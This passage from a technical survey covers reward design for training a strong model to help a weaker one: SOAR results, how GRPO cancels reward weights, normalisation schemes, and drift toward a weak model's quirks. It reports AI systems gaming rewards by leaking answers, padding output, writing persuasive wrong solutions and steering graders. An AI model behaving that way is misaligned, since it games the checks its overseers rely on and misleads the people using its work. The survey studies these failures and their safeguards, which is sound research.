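| With the sets that led to promotions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 / 12.0 |
| With 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

SOAR's problems clearly improved performance over using the hard problems alone, though success on a single attempt stayed very low. On MATH, the single-attempt success rate rose from 0.5 to 1.7 percent with the promoted sets.

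SOAR's main advantage over the learnability reward is reliability. One of the three learnability helpers wrote problems from which students learned little or nothing, which pulled down the average, while some of the others were highly effective. Results with SOAR's helpers varied much less. The learnability helpers also wrote more repetitive problems, scoring 10.8 on a measure of how many distinct ideas 128 problems contain, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and 32.0 to 34.7 for SOAR's helpers.

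A reward that pushed less strongly toward hard problems might have done better. Sundaram and colleagues say the learnability reward favours problems that the student solves about half the time, but their paper's formula gives such a problem only 0.5, compared with 0.97 for a problem solved once in 32 attempts. The formula therefore pushes the helper toward problems that the student almost never solves.

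The untrained model's problems also helped students, sometimes as much as SOAR's, but less consistently. SOAR's training apparently made an existing skill more reliable. The trained helper was no better than the untrained model at solving the target problems, which is further evidence that helping a student and solving problems are separate skills.

Sundaram and colleagues also checked whether extra computation alone would explain the gains. Sampling four times as many answers to each hard problem raised the MATH score to only 12.4 percent. But this control used far less computation than SOAR. A SOAR run used 32 graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 processor-hours, while training one new student took about 100. More of the same training might not have helped, though, since scores on the hard problems alone declined late in training.

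### Problems with wrong answers

Many of the useful problems had wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each problem was well posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether its stated answer was correct.

| Source of problems | Well posed (percent) | Correct answer (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 23.2 |
| Learnability helpers | 63.5 | 55.5 |
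| SOAR helpers | 70.0 | 36.5 |
| Sets that led to promotions | 64.6 | 32.8 |

They conclude that for a model that has stopped improving, coherent and varied questions matter more than correct answers.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a set of problems can be useful even if most of its answers are wrong. The learnability helpers' problems were more often correct but also far more repetitive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness. Wrong answers may do little harm without being useful. If none of a student's attempts matches the stated answer, the student gets almost no signal from that problem, so the correct third of the set could account for most of the learning. Training students on the same problems with the answers corrected, or with the faulty problems removed, would show which explanation is right.

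### Delay, noise and credit

SOAR trains 3,200 students over 200 updates and gets 800 rewards from them, one for each set of problems. Cetin and colleagues' helper received 1,024 rewards in a single update. Each SOAR update also has to wait until all sixteen of its students have been trained and tested.

The rewards are also noisy. If one of the four students trained on a set solves one more target problem, the set's reward rises by 1/256, or about 0.004. A difference of 0.01 between two sets can therefore come from two or three lucky answers. Averaging over four students instead of using one halves the random error from student training, and halving it again would take sixteen students per set.

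Crediting individual problems is even harder. Suppose the four sets earn rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Subtracting the average reward of the other three sets from each gives advantages of about +0.013, 0, 0 and −0.013. The update then makes all 64 problems in the best set more probable, including any garbled ones, and makes even an excellent problem in the worst set less probable. Only many updates can separate good problems from bad ones that happened to be in the same set.

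In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had similar difficulties training a single model to write its own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes notes on it, trains on the notes, and then answers questions without the passage. Each reward takes 30 to 45 seconds to compute, so computing them one after another for the 250 sets of notes in a round would take two to three hours. GRPO and PPO were unstable, so Zweiger and colleagues kept the notes that helped most and trained the model to imitate them. Accuracy was 39.7 percent with the untrained model's notes and 47.0 percent after two rounds, slightly above the 46.3 percent with notes from GPT-4.1. Because the same model writes the notes and learns from them, rewards measured on an earlier version go out of date as the model changes. SOAR mostly avoids this by resetting its student.

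### Cheaper measures of progress

In *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier system for classifying images, a teacher network labels images and a student takes only one training step on those labels. The teacher's update then depends on how well the student classifies images with known labels. The student reached 90.2 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, 1.6 points above the previous record.

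Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, address the problem of assigning credit to individual training examples. They estimate that giving one reward per training run could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method instead gives each example a weight of 1 and calculates how the student's final score would change if that weight rose slightly. The example's reward is this derivative. The method is precise enough to have taught a helper to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases wrote a QR code into its weights. But it needs a score that changes smoothly with the student's weights, such as the likelihood of the correct answers, so it can't use SOAR's count of correct answers. *Optimsyn* (2026) likewise rewards a data generator with an estimate of each example's influence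 on the target model.

Another option is to predict the gain. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, train a helper to propose changes to how another model is built and trained. Testing every proposal would take 25,600 training runs and about 1.15 million processor-hours, and would cost more than $16 million, so they have a frozen language model predict each gain from the records of 100 real experiments. When the records stayed fixed, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because training favoured proposals whose gains the predictor overestimated. Lin and colleagues therefore periodically test some of the highest-rated proposals and add the results to the records. The likelihood reward of Cetin and colleagues could become unreliable in the same way, even though it correlates strongly with later student performance.

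Even a reward for difficulty can take too long to compute. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, want problems that a target model solves one to three times in eight attempts, but a single attempt in software engineering can take tens of minutes. So they train a small classifier to predict the outcome from the internal activity of a frozen model. For a target model with 3 billion weights, the share of coding problems in the desired range rose from 10.1 to 20.0 percent. Training against one fixed classifier also narrowed the problems toward a single topic, much as the learnability reward did, and using the lowest score from several classifiers reduced this narrowing. Their main measure of success is the share of problems in the range, which doesn't show how much a model learns from them.

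### Preparing a helper on the student's unfinished work

In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the helper before the student learns anything, so the rewards can be computed without training the student. Their helper is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, and the student has 1.7 billion. The student writes solutions, and the trainer cuts each one at a random point between 15 and 85 percent of its length. The helper continues from the cut and earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the reward does not depend on how much the student improves. This reverses the roles in the transfer reward of *Beyond Correctness*, in which the weak model finishes the helper's reasoning.

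The trainer then freezes the helper and uses it to correct the student's own solutions token by token, as in the method of Ardywibowo and colleagues. In the full method, the helper can also take over at points where it would write a word such as "Wait" and the student probably would not. It can do this at most twice per solution, for up to 256 tokens each time.

Ma and colleagues compared three versions of the helper. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on eight sets of mathematics problems.

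| Helper | Helper alone, from the start | Helper continuing student's work | Student, no takeovers | Student, with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 39.96 | 45.33 |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.60 | 54.15 | 39.37 | 45.35 |
| Trained on student's partial work | 60.20 | 56.70 | 41.26 | 47.65 |

Training the helper on whole problems improved its own solving by 3.8 points but barely helped the student. A helper trained on partial work was a slightly worse solver than that one but a better teacher, by about 2 points. The takeovers added more, 5 to 6 points with every helper. The helper trained on partial work kept its lead over the one trained on whole problems in three runs with takeovers, and it also helped a student with 0.6 billion weights whose partial work it had never seen.

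Preparing the helper took 128 updates with 256 continuations each and no student training. The helper also can't raise its reward by leaking answers to the student or exploiting the student's quirks, because the student's reaction doesn't affect the reward. But this also means the continuation doesn't have to be useful to the student. A helper that announces a fresh start and solves the whole problem again earns as much as one that finds the student's mistake and explains it.

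## Combining the weak model's signal with a task reward

Many systems combine the weak model's signal with a task reward, because rewarding correctness alone, as Ma and colleagues do, does not measure whether the weak model can use the text, and rewarding only the weak model's score can favour a convincing wrong solution. How they combine the two matters most when the signals conflict.

### Five rules and one example

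Suppose a helper writes two solutions to the same problem. One is correct but hard to follow, with a task reward of 1 and a weak-model score of 0.3. The other is wrong but convincing, with a task reward of 0 and a score of 0.9. In the table, c is the task reward, w is the weak model's score, λ is a weight, and u is the weak model's unaided score.

| Rule | Reward | Correct, hard to follow | Wrong, convincing | Used by |
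|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | c + λw | 1 + 0.3λ | 0.9λ | Lee and colleagues |
| Gating | c × w | 0.3 | 0 | Kirchner and colleagues, with −2 instead of 0 |
| Penalising | w − λ(1 − c) | 0.3 | 0.9 − λ | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with a judge's verdict as c |
| Blocking | c × (w − u) | 0.3 − u | 0 | Xu and colleagues, with two gates as c |
| Splitting | c for a solver, w for a translator | 1 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.9 | Kim and Lee, with a penalty for changing the answer |

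Under addition, the wrong solution gets a higher reward when 0.9λ > 1 + 0.3λ, or λ > 1.67 approximately. In general, this threshold for λ is 1 divided by the amount by which the wrong solution's w exceeds the correct solution's. If w stays between 0 and 1, that difference can't exceed 1, so any λ below 1 gives correct solutions the higher reward.

Lee and colleagues give their transfer reward a relative weight of 10, far above this limit. This is less risky than it looks, because the weak model earns that reward only by reaching the known answer. A verifier score lacks this safeguard because a verifier can accept a wrong answer.

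Under gating, a wrong solution can never score higher than a correct one. But all wrong solutions get the same reward, whether they are clearly written with one slip or gibberish, so the helper learns nothing about clarity from them. Simple multiplication also gives a correct solution almost nothing if the weak model cannot follow it. The reward c × (1 + λw) avoids this by giving 1 for correctness and adding a bonus for clarity only to correct solutions. The gated reward of Kirchner and colleagues trained worse than one that put convincingness first, even though gating is the safest rule in theory.

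Penalising looks like a different rule from adding, but the formula can be rearranged:

w − λ(1 − c) = λ × (c + w/λ) − λ

This rule is equivalent to addition with a weight of 1/λ, multiplied by λ and shifted down by λ. In the example, the penalty must exceed 0.6 to keep the correct solution ahead, which corresponds to a weight below 1.67. GRPO's normalisation removes the shift and the multiplication, so the two rules produce the same training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' stricter variant gives every rejected conversation the same fixed reward, which is a form of gating.

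With blocking, unlike gating, the weak model never reads the faulty text. This suits tutoring, where one bad message would otherwise affect the score of every good one. But if the weak model's unaided score is 0.36, the correct solution in the example earns −0.06, which is less than the 0 earned by the blocked wrong solution.

Splitting prevents the two example solutions from being compared on clarity. Kim and Lee's translator writes each group of texts from a single solver solution, so the texts that keep its answer are either all correct or all wrong. The translator cannot repair a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee note in their proof that a faithful translator given a wrong solution has the same task as a sneaky one, which is to make the verifier accept an error.

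### How GRPO cancels the weight

A designer who wants correctness to come first might add the weak model's score with a tiny weight, such as 0.01. GRPO can undo this choice. If every solution in a group has the same task reward, only λw varies within the group, and its standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of w. The weight then cancels:

advantage = λ(w − mean of w) / (λ × standard deviation of w) = (w − mean of w) / standard deviation of w

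Suppose four correct solutions have weak-model scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35. With λ = 0.01, their rewards are 1.0030, 1.0031, 1.0032 and 1.0035. Their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, and these stay the same with λ = 10.

If a wrong solution with a score of 0.9 replaces the second one, correctness accounts for almost all of the differences in advantage. The three correct solutions each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. The gap between the clearest and the least clear correct solution falls from 2.67 to about 0.001. So with the same weight, clarity can determine the advantages in one group and have almost no effect in another.

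Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same cancellation in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for a bonus based on a model's own token probabilities. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite complete. With their constant of one millionth, the weight in the example would have to fall to about 0.00005 before the advantages halved.

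The cancellation becomes more common as the helper improves. If a helper solves a problem 50 percent of the time, all eight solutions in a group are correct in 0.4 percent of groups. That share rises to 17 percent at a success rate of 80 percent, 66 percent at 95 percent, and 92 percent at 99 percent. Late in training, the helper may learn almost entirely from the weak model's score, even though the weight has not changed.

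That may be what the designer wants, since a helper that is always correct can still become clearer. But Gwak and Ritter point out that any bonus that varies, even a random one, produces updates in groups that would otherwise produce none. An experiment that adds a bonus therefore needs a control for this effect. They compared their bonus with random scores and suggest shuffling the real bonuses among the solutions in each group as a closer control.

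The more serious failure occurs on problems the helper can't solve. When every solution in a group is wrong, addition gives the most convincing one the highest advantage, however small the weight λ is. Keeping λ below 1.67 in the example protects a correct solution only when the group contains one. Under gating, wrong solutions all earn 0, so a group of them causes no update. Gating doesn't prevent the cancellation when every solution in a group is correct, but such a group contains no errors to reward.

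*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two solutions, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reward is larger. In the example, the correct solution's reward is higher by 0.04 at λ = 1.6, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +1 and the wrong solution −1. At λ = 1.7, the wrong solution's reward is higher by 0.02, and the advantages swap.

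The simplest remedy is to skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does. The best of the four correct solutions then gets an advantage of 0.0003 instead of 1.60. Xu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch, which preserves the relative sizes of different groups' advantages. They also subtract a penalty of 0.5 for malformed and repeated messages after the division, so that the penalty isn't rescaled.

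### Normalising each reward separately

Another approach is to normalise each reward before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, were concerned with a different loss of information. If two outputs have total rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the totals were 0 and 2, although in the second case the better output satisfied two requirements instead of one. Their method computes

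total advantage = λ₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁) + λ₂ × (r₂ − mean of r₂) / (standard deviation of r₂)

and then rescales the totals across the whole batch.

This also largely solves the problem of the vanishing weight. When every solution in a group is correct, the task reward term is zero, and the term for the weak model's score keeps its weight. With λ = 0.01, the four solutions get −0.011, −0.005, 0 and +0.016 before the final rescaling. The rescaling keeps these values small compared with those in groups that contain both right and wrong solutions. If no such mixed groups remain in the batch, the rescaling cancels the weight again.

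Liu and colleagues first tested the method on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Correct format (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
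| Separate normalisation | 32.8 | 80.7 |

GRPO failed when the division by the standard deviation was removed, so removing it is a risky remedy, even though it is the simplest. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. The difference in reward scales may also have contributed, because the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the reward for format only from 0 to 1. When the outputs in a group tie on correctness, standard GRPO scales the differences in format reward up to full size, which may be why the model learned the format at all.

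They also trained models on mathematics with rewards for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and models maximised it first, at the expense of accuracy. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. On AIME problems, this condition raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with separate normalisation, and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent with separate normalisation and from 2.1 to 29.2 percent with GRPO. Of these four setups, only separate normalisation with the condition improved on the untrained model's accuracy of 55.4 percent.

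If convincing a weak model is easier than being correct, a low weight on its score may be just as ineffective. But none of these experiments used a weak model's score as a reward, and a length limit is a much simpler target.

Separate normalisation also has the drawback of ignoring how large the differences in each reward were, because it measures them in standard deviations. In a group with only the two example solutions, the correct one gets +1 for the task and −λ for the weak model's score, and the wrong one gets the reverse. The wrong solution therefore gets the higher total once λ exceeds 1, compared with 1.67 under plain addition. If the weak model's scores were 0.30 and 0.31, the limit would still be 1, whereas under plain addition it would be 100.

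*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing et al., 2026) keeps the differences at their original size. It adds the weighted rewards, subtracts the mean, and divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. A reward that is constant within the group is left out of this sum. When every solution in a group is correct, the task reward is constant, so the divisor is 1 and the weight on the weak model's signal keeps its full effect.

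The formula has a weakness when two rewards are exactly opposed. In the group with the two example solutions, the task reward and the weak model's score have a correlation of −1, so the correlations sum to zero. Only a tiny constant then prevents division by zero, and the advantages would be enormous. Exact opposition is less likely in larger groups, but a helper that can give up correctness to be more convincing might come close to it.

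Hu and colleagues compared the methods on coding problems, using seven rewards and models of four sizes. Separate normalisation's average score over four sets of problems was within 0.2 points of GRPO's on the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher on the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Their own method beat GRPO at every size, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. The advantage of separate normalisation therefore seems to depend on the task and the model.

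### When there is no task reward

A task reward has no effect if every text earns it. This happens when the strong model starts from a correct solution, as do the helper of Cetin and colleagues and the tutor of Xu and colleagues. In both systems, the known answer instead affects the reward through the weak model's performance. This rewards the strong model for leading the weak model to the right answer, but doesn't ensure that its statements along the way are true. Rainier, for example, generated false facts.

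Known answers can also influence the reward through the weak model's training. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, but they had trained the verifier on known answers. In Kim and Lee's split system, a program can check whether the translator kept the solver's answer without access to the correct one, but the solver and verifier were both trained on known answers.

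When no answers are known, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier could rely on whether solutions are consistent with each other or on how convincing they are. They also suggest training on problems with known answers and hoping that the clarity carries over to other fields. They tested neither idea.

Gwak and Ritter rewarded consistency in a single model, without a separate reader. Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight solutions to each of 30 AIME problems, and they treated the most common answer to each problem as correct. A solution earned 1 if its answer matched and −1 if it didn't. Matching solutions also gained or lost up to 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varied over the text. Average accuracy on four benchmarks, including the 30 training problems, was 2.08 points higher than with the majority vote alone.

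*Two is better than one* (2026) also trains without known answers by combining a vote among the model's answers with a reward for confidence. Adding the two before normalising lowered accuracy because the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the updates. Normalising them separately avoided this.

A majority vote is a poor substitute for a known answer. On 300 problems from AIME 2026 and two other sets, Qwen3-1.7B's most common answer was right 25.9 percent of the time, averaged over votes of two, four and eight solutions. When all eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, they all earn the same reward for agreement, so only the bonus differs between them. GRPO's normalization then cancels the weight on the bonus, and the model is trained at full strength to prefer some of the wrong solutions over others.

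## How training drifts toward the weak model's quirks, and how to detect it

A task reward can keep a helper from getting a higher reward with wrong answers, but it can't show why the weak model's part of the reward rose. The trainer sees the same number whether the helper's text explained something or set off a reaction that only this weak model has.

### Real help and quirks in one number

Write the reward for a text as

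reward = H + Q

where H is real help, which other readers would also get from the text, and Q is an effect peculiar to the weak model that computes the reward. Training makes high-reward texts more probable without telling the two parts apart. Which part grows faster depends on how much each varies among the texts the helper currently writes. If training multiplies every text's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, a small further push changes the averages in these proportions:

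change in average H ∝ variance of H + covariance of H and Q

change in average Q ∝ variance of Q + covariance of H and Q

Suppose real help (H) and the weak model's quirks (Q) are uncorrelated parts of the reward, with starting variances of 4 and 1. Real help then accounts for four-fifths of the rise in reward. Once the helper writes clear explanations nearly every time, its texts differ little in how much they help. If the variance of H has fallen to 0.25 while that of Q is still 1, real help accounts for only a fifth of the rise. The updates stay large even then because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

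Quirks unrelated to help waste effort but do not reduce help. Average H falls only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of H. This happens when the texts that exploit the weak model are also the ones that explain least, such as those that give a copied solution instead of the reasoning.

The same reasoning gives an early test for drift. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) derives, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a substitute reward should raise an expert's reward as long as the two rewards correlate positively on the prompts in use. A trainer could compute this correlation on a sample of the helper's texts, using a held-out reader's reward in place of the expert's. The trainer would need to repeat the test during training because the variances change.

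### How much optimisation a flawed scorer can bear

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a related setting, where a reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the small ones, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

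gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The constant α governs the early gain and β the later loss. The gold score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at a divergence of 7.4 and a gold score of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves it to a divergence of 20 and a score of 1.79. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so they could bear more optimisation.

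Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights and found that the larger one did not exploit the scorer more, since gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This is mildly reassuring for training a strong model to help a weaker one, but they tried only two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. Their numbers also don't carry over directly, because a solve-rate reward depends on whether an answer is correct, while a preference model only estimates how good a response is.

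*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization, and smaller models relied more on length.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one by proving that

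gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the responses' true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are candidates for a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5 and the ceiling on the gain by only 38 percent. Divergence beyond the logarithm gains nothing that the data can support. The square-root form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion weights.

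For a verifier trained on labelled solutions, this suggests that adding labels very slowly increases how far the strong model can safely be optimised against it. M does not apply to a frozen student, because nobody trains it on judgements of what helps.

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a policy trains against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones in validation, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses during policy training.

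### Five ways to earn reward without helping

The best-documented quirk is handing over the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' unpenalised tutor did this in nine out of ten conversations, and Cetin and colleagues' helper copied the solution when they removed the KL term. This can happen even when the reward doesn't favour it. When Macina and colleagues removed Eduardo's two checks, the tutor gave away solutions about twice as often, but the student's gain barely changed. On the same test, PedagogicalRL's tutor and its untrained starting model, which usually gave the solution away, produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. This suggests that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts.

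Training can also drift toward long or repetitive outputs. Cetin and colleagues' helper padded its explanations when the reward only averaged over tokens, and Chang and colleagues' dialogues more than doubled in length. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how this can start. Before training began, Qwen3-4B, the scoring model, gave high scores to a few defective responses that were apparently long and repetitive, and training then made such responses common. Excluding them from the updates let the model recover, and starting from a cleaner model avoided the collapse.

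Some text affects only one model, such as the unreadable prompts from RLPrompt and the grammatical but irrelevant prompts from Batorski and colleagues. The latter lost much of their effect when used on another model.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, it learned to write persuasive solutions that were mostly wrong. A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) showed a similar pattern under a different flawed reward. After GRPO training, its answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions had dropped by 43 percentage points.

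Finally, the strong model can steer the weak model into exploiting a flaw in whatever grades its answer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a case from a production system that finds and explains defects. An automatic edit to its prompt introduced vocabulary that a judge model preferred. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the precision of the defect-finding did not change. The system's weights never changed, so a strong model that writes text for a frozen weak model could have the same effect.

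### What subliminal learning implies

A model can also pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning and found it when both models started from the same weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the trait transfers because the prompt about owls shifts the first model's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on that model's output produces a similar shift in the second model. Different models represent the same trait by different directions, so training on the numbers does little to pass the trait to a model from another family.

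The limit is less strict than it first appeared. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was much weaker than between identical models. When both models were the same, 97 percent of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

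Models can pass on skills this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student improved at counting letters after training on a skilled model's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student from a different base model did not.

The transfer works by changing the student's weights, so none of this can happen to a frozen reader. It also doesn't show that a helper can covertly steer a frozen reader through the prompt. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told frozen Llama models to love a certain number and measured how this shifted their favourite animal. The associations between numbers and animals were weak, with average correlations of about 0.1, even though the prompt pushed the number openly. The unreadable prompts are better evidence that odd text can influence a frozen reader.

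Subliminal learning matters when a student trains on the helper's text. In SOAR, the helper and student start as the same model, the condition under which transfer is strongest. The helper was no better than the untrained model at the target problems, so it had little hidden skill to pass on, but it could pass on other traits it had acquired in training.

The reader might also influence the helper. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences by letting a student write text and moving its next-token probabilities toward those of a frozen teacher. Cetin and colleagues' KL term has a similar form, since it rewards the helper for staying close to the frozen reader's probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also transfers the reader's unrelated preferences to the helper.

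### Simulated students and real ones

A helper can avoid exploiting the quirks of any particular model and still learn to teach a student that doesn't behave like a person. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* measures how simulated students differ from real ones, using chats between human tutors and middle-school students on the mathematics platform Eedi. Scarlatos and colleagues had models predict a student's next message and compared the prediction with what the student wrote.

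| Simulated student | Same kind of message (percent) | Same mistake when the real student made one (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, also given a summary of the actual conversation | 51 | 19 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights, trained on real chats | 66 | 8 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, trained on real chats | 67 | 7 |

The prompted students were right too often and too wordy. Even with a sample conversation to imitate, GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 words per message, compared with 4.1 for real students. In *TutorUp* (2025), which used simulated students to train human tutors, two participants also complained that the students were "too smart". Matching one particular mistake is a strict test, because a real student might make a different one on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues do not know what score is attainable. But a match rate of 2 percent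 leaves little doubt that a model can act like a student without making the student's errors.

PedagogicalRL, Sherpa and Eduardo largely avoid the acting problem, because their frozen students attempt the problems themselves and make genuine mistakes. But an 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes may not resemble a twelve-year-old's. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that such a student lacks human working memory, emotions and the misconceptions of a developing learner. A model can use a dense worked step as soon as it reads it, so training on model students does little to teach a tutor to slow down.

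### Flattering the weak model or the grader

People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them. One proposal would remove this incentive by rewarding a helper model for how much its feedback improves a weaker model's answer. The weak model drafts a solution and asks for feedback. The helper solves the problem too and replies, the weak model revises, and a grader scores both versions.

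The argument that this reward discourages flattering the weak model holds up well. Praise doesn't change the draft, so it earns no reward, while pointing out a mistake is rewarded if the weak model can then fix it. The strong model also benefits from working out what the weak model has misunderstood. Praise is the safest reply when the draft is already correct, but then it is also accurate.

According to the proposal, any reward for the revised answer may still contain biases, and the helper may nudge the weak model toward them. If the grader likes flattering answers, the helper earns more by getting the weak model to flatter the grader. Wahi's case shows that text can affect a frozen model in this way. The danger is small when a program checks a numerical answer and much greater when a model grades an essay.

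The author expects such steering to be noticeable, because the weak model would have to be talked into cheating or fail to see that the solution cheats. Persuasion would probably leave visible traces. But a weak model can be expected to miss what is wrong with a solution, and advice such as "state the conclusion more firmly" looks like ordinary editing.

The proposal adds a third, still weaker model to stop the helper from simply giving the solution. This model receives the problem, the draft and the helper's reply. If it succeeds with the reply but not with the draft alone, the helper has made the problem too easy. The reward could then be the weak model's gain minus the third model's gain.

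| Helper's reply | Weak model's gain | Third model's gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A clear explanation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| The answer itself | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The check catches the leaked answer, since copying takes no skill. It might also catch crude tricks on the grader, such as a favoured phrase that any model can add. But it ranks the clear explanation below the hint, because a weaker reader can also follow the explanation. That may be acceptable in tutoring, where the student should do some of the work. It is the wrong incentive for oversight, which needs text that even a weak reader can check. The result also depends on how capable the third model is. If it is nearly as capable as the weak model, almost any help counts as too much. If it is far less capable, a solution missing only its last step may pass.

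### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Answer handed over | Length or repetition | Text for one model | Persuasion | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out readers from other families | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Several weak models in training | No | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Retraining the weak model | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Staying close to a reference model | No | Partly | Only gibberish | No | No |
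| Trials with people | Yes, on new problems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Trainers can detect drift toward one weak model's quirks by also measuring the gain for a held-out weak model, one not used in training. A sign of drift is that the gain rises for the weak model used in training but stalls for the held-out one. The size of the gap between the two gains is harder to interpret. Sherpa's training helped Gemma students less than the students it was trained with, but the Gemma model is also smaller, so the gap may reflect ability instead of quirks.

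A check for this drift should use a model from another family. Cetin and colleagues found that their reward barely changed when they swapped the reader for another Qwen model, but this is weak evidence that the reward doesn't depend on one reader's quirks, because both readers share a base. The collapse in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* also recurred with two larger Qwen3 scorers, so a check within the family would have missed it. Transfer across families is possible, as *Allspark* (2026) found with a small helper that takes turns reasoning with larger models that weren't used in its training.

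Testing with a held-out reader won't reveal a leaked answer, because any model can copy it. Answer gates address leaks more directly, as does testing on a new problem with the helper's text hidden.

Training with several weak models reduces the effect of their quirks. If the reward averages n weak models whose quirks are independent, the variance of Q falls to 1/n of its value with one model. In the late-training example above, real help accounts for 20 percent of the rise in reward with one model, 50 percent with four and 69 percent with nine. Quirks that all the models share do not average out, and models trained on similar text probably share many. Each added model also requires more compute. Macina and colleagues, who trained against one frozen student, recommend varied students for future work. *StudentSim* uses less compute by fitting one simulator to many people, so that the reward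 is not tied to any individual.

Retraining the weak model removes exploits after they appear. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. Doubling k therefore always adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

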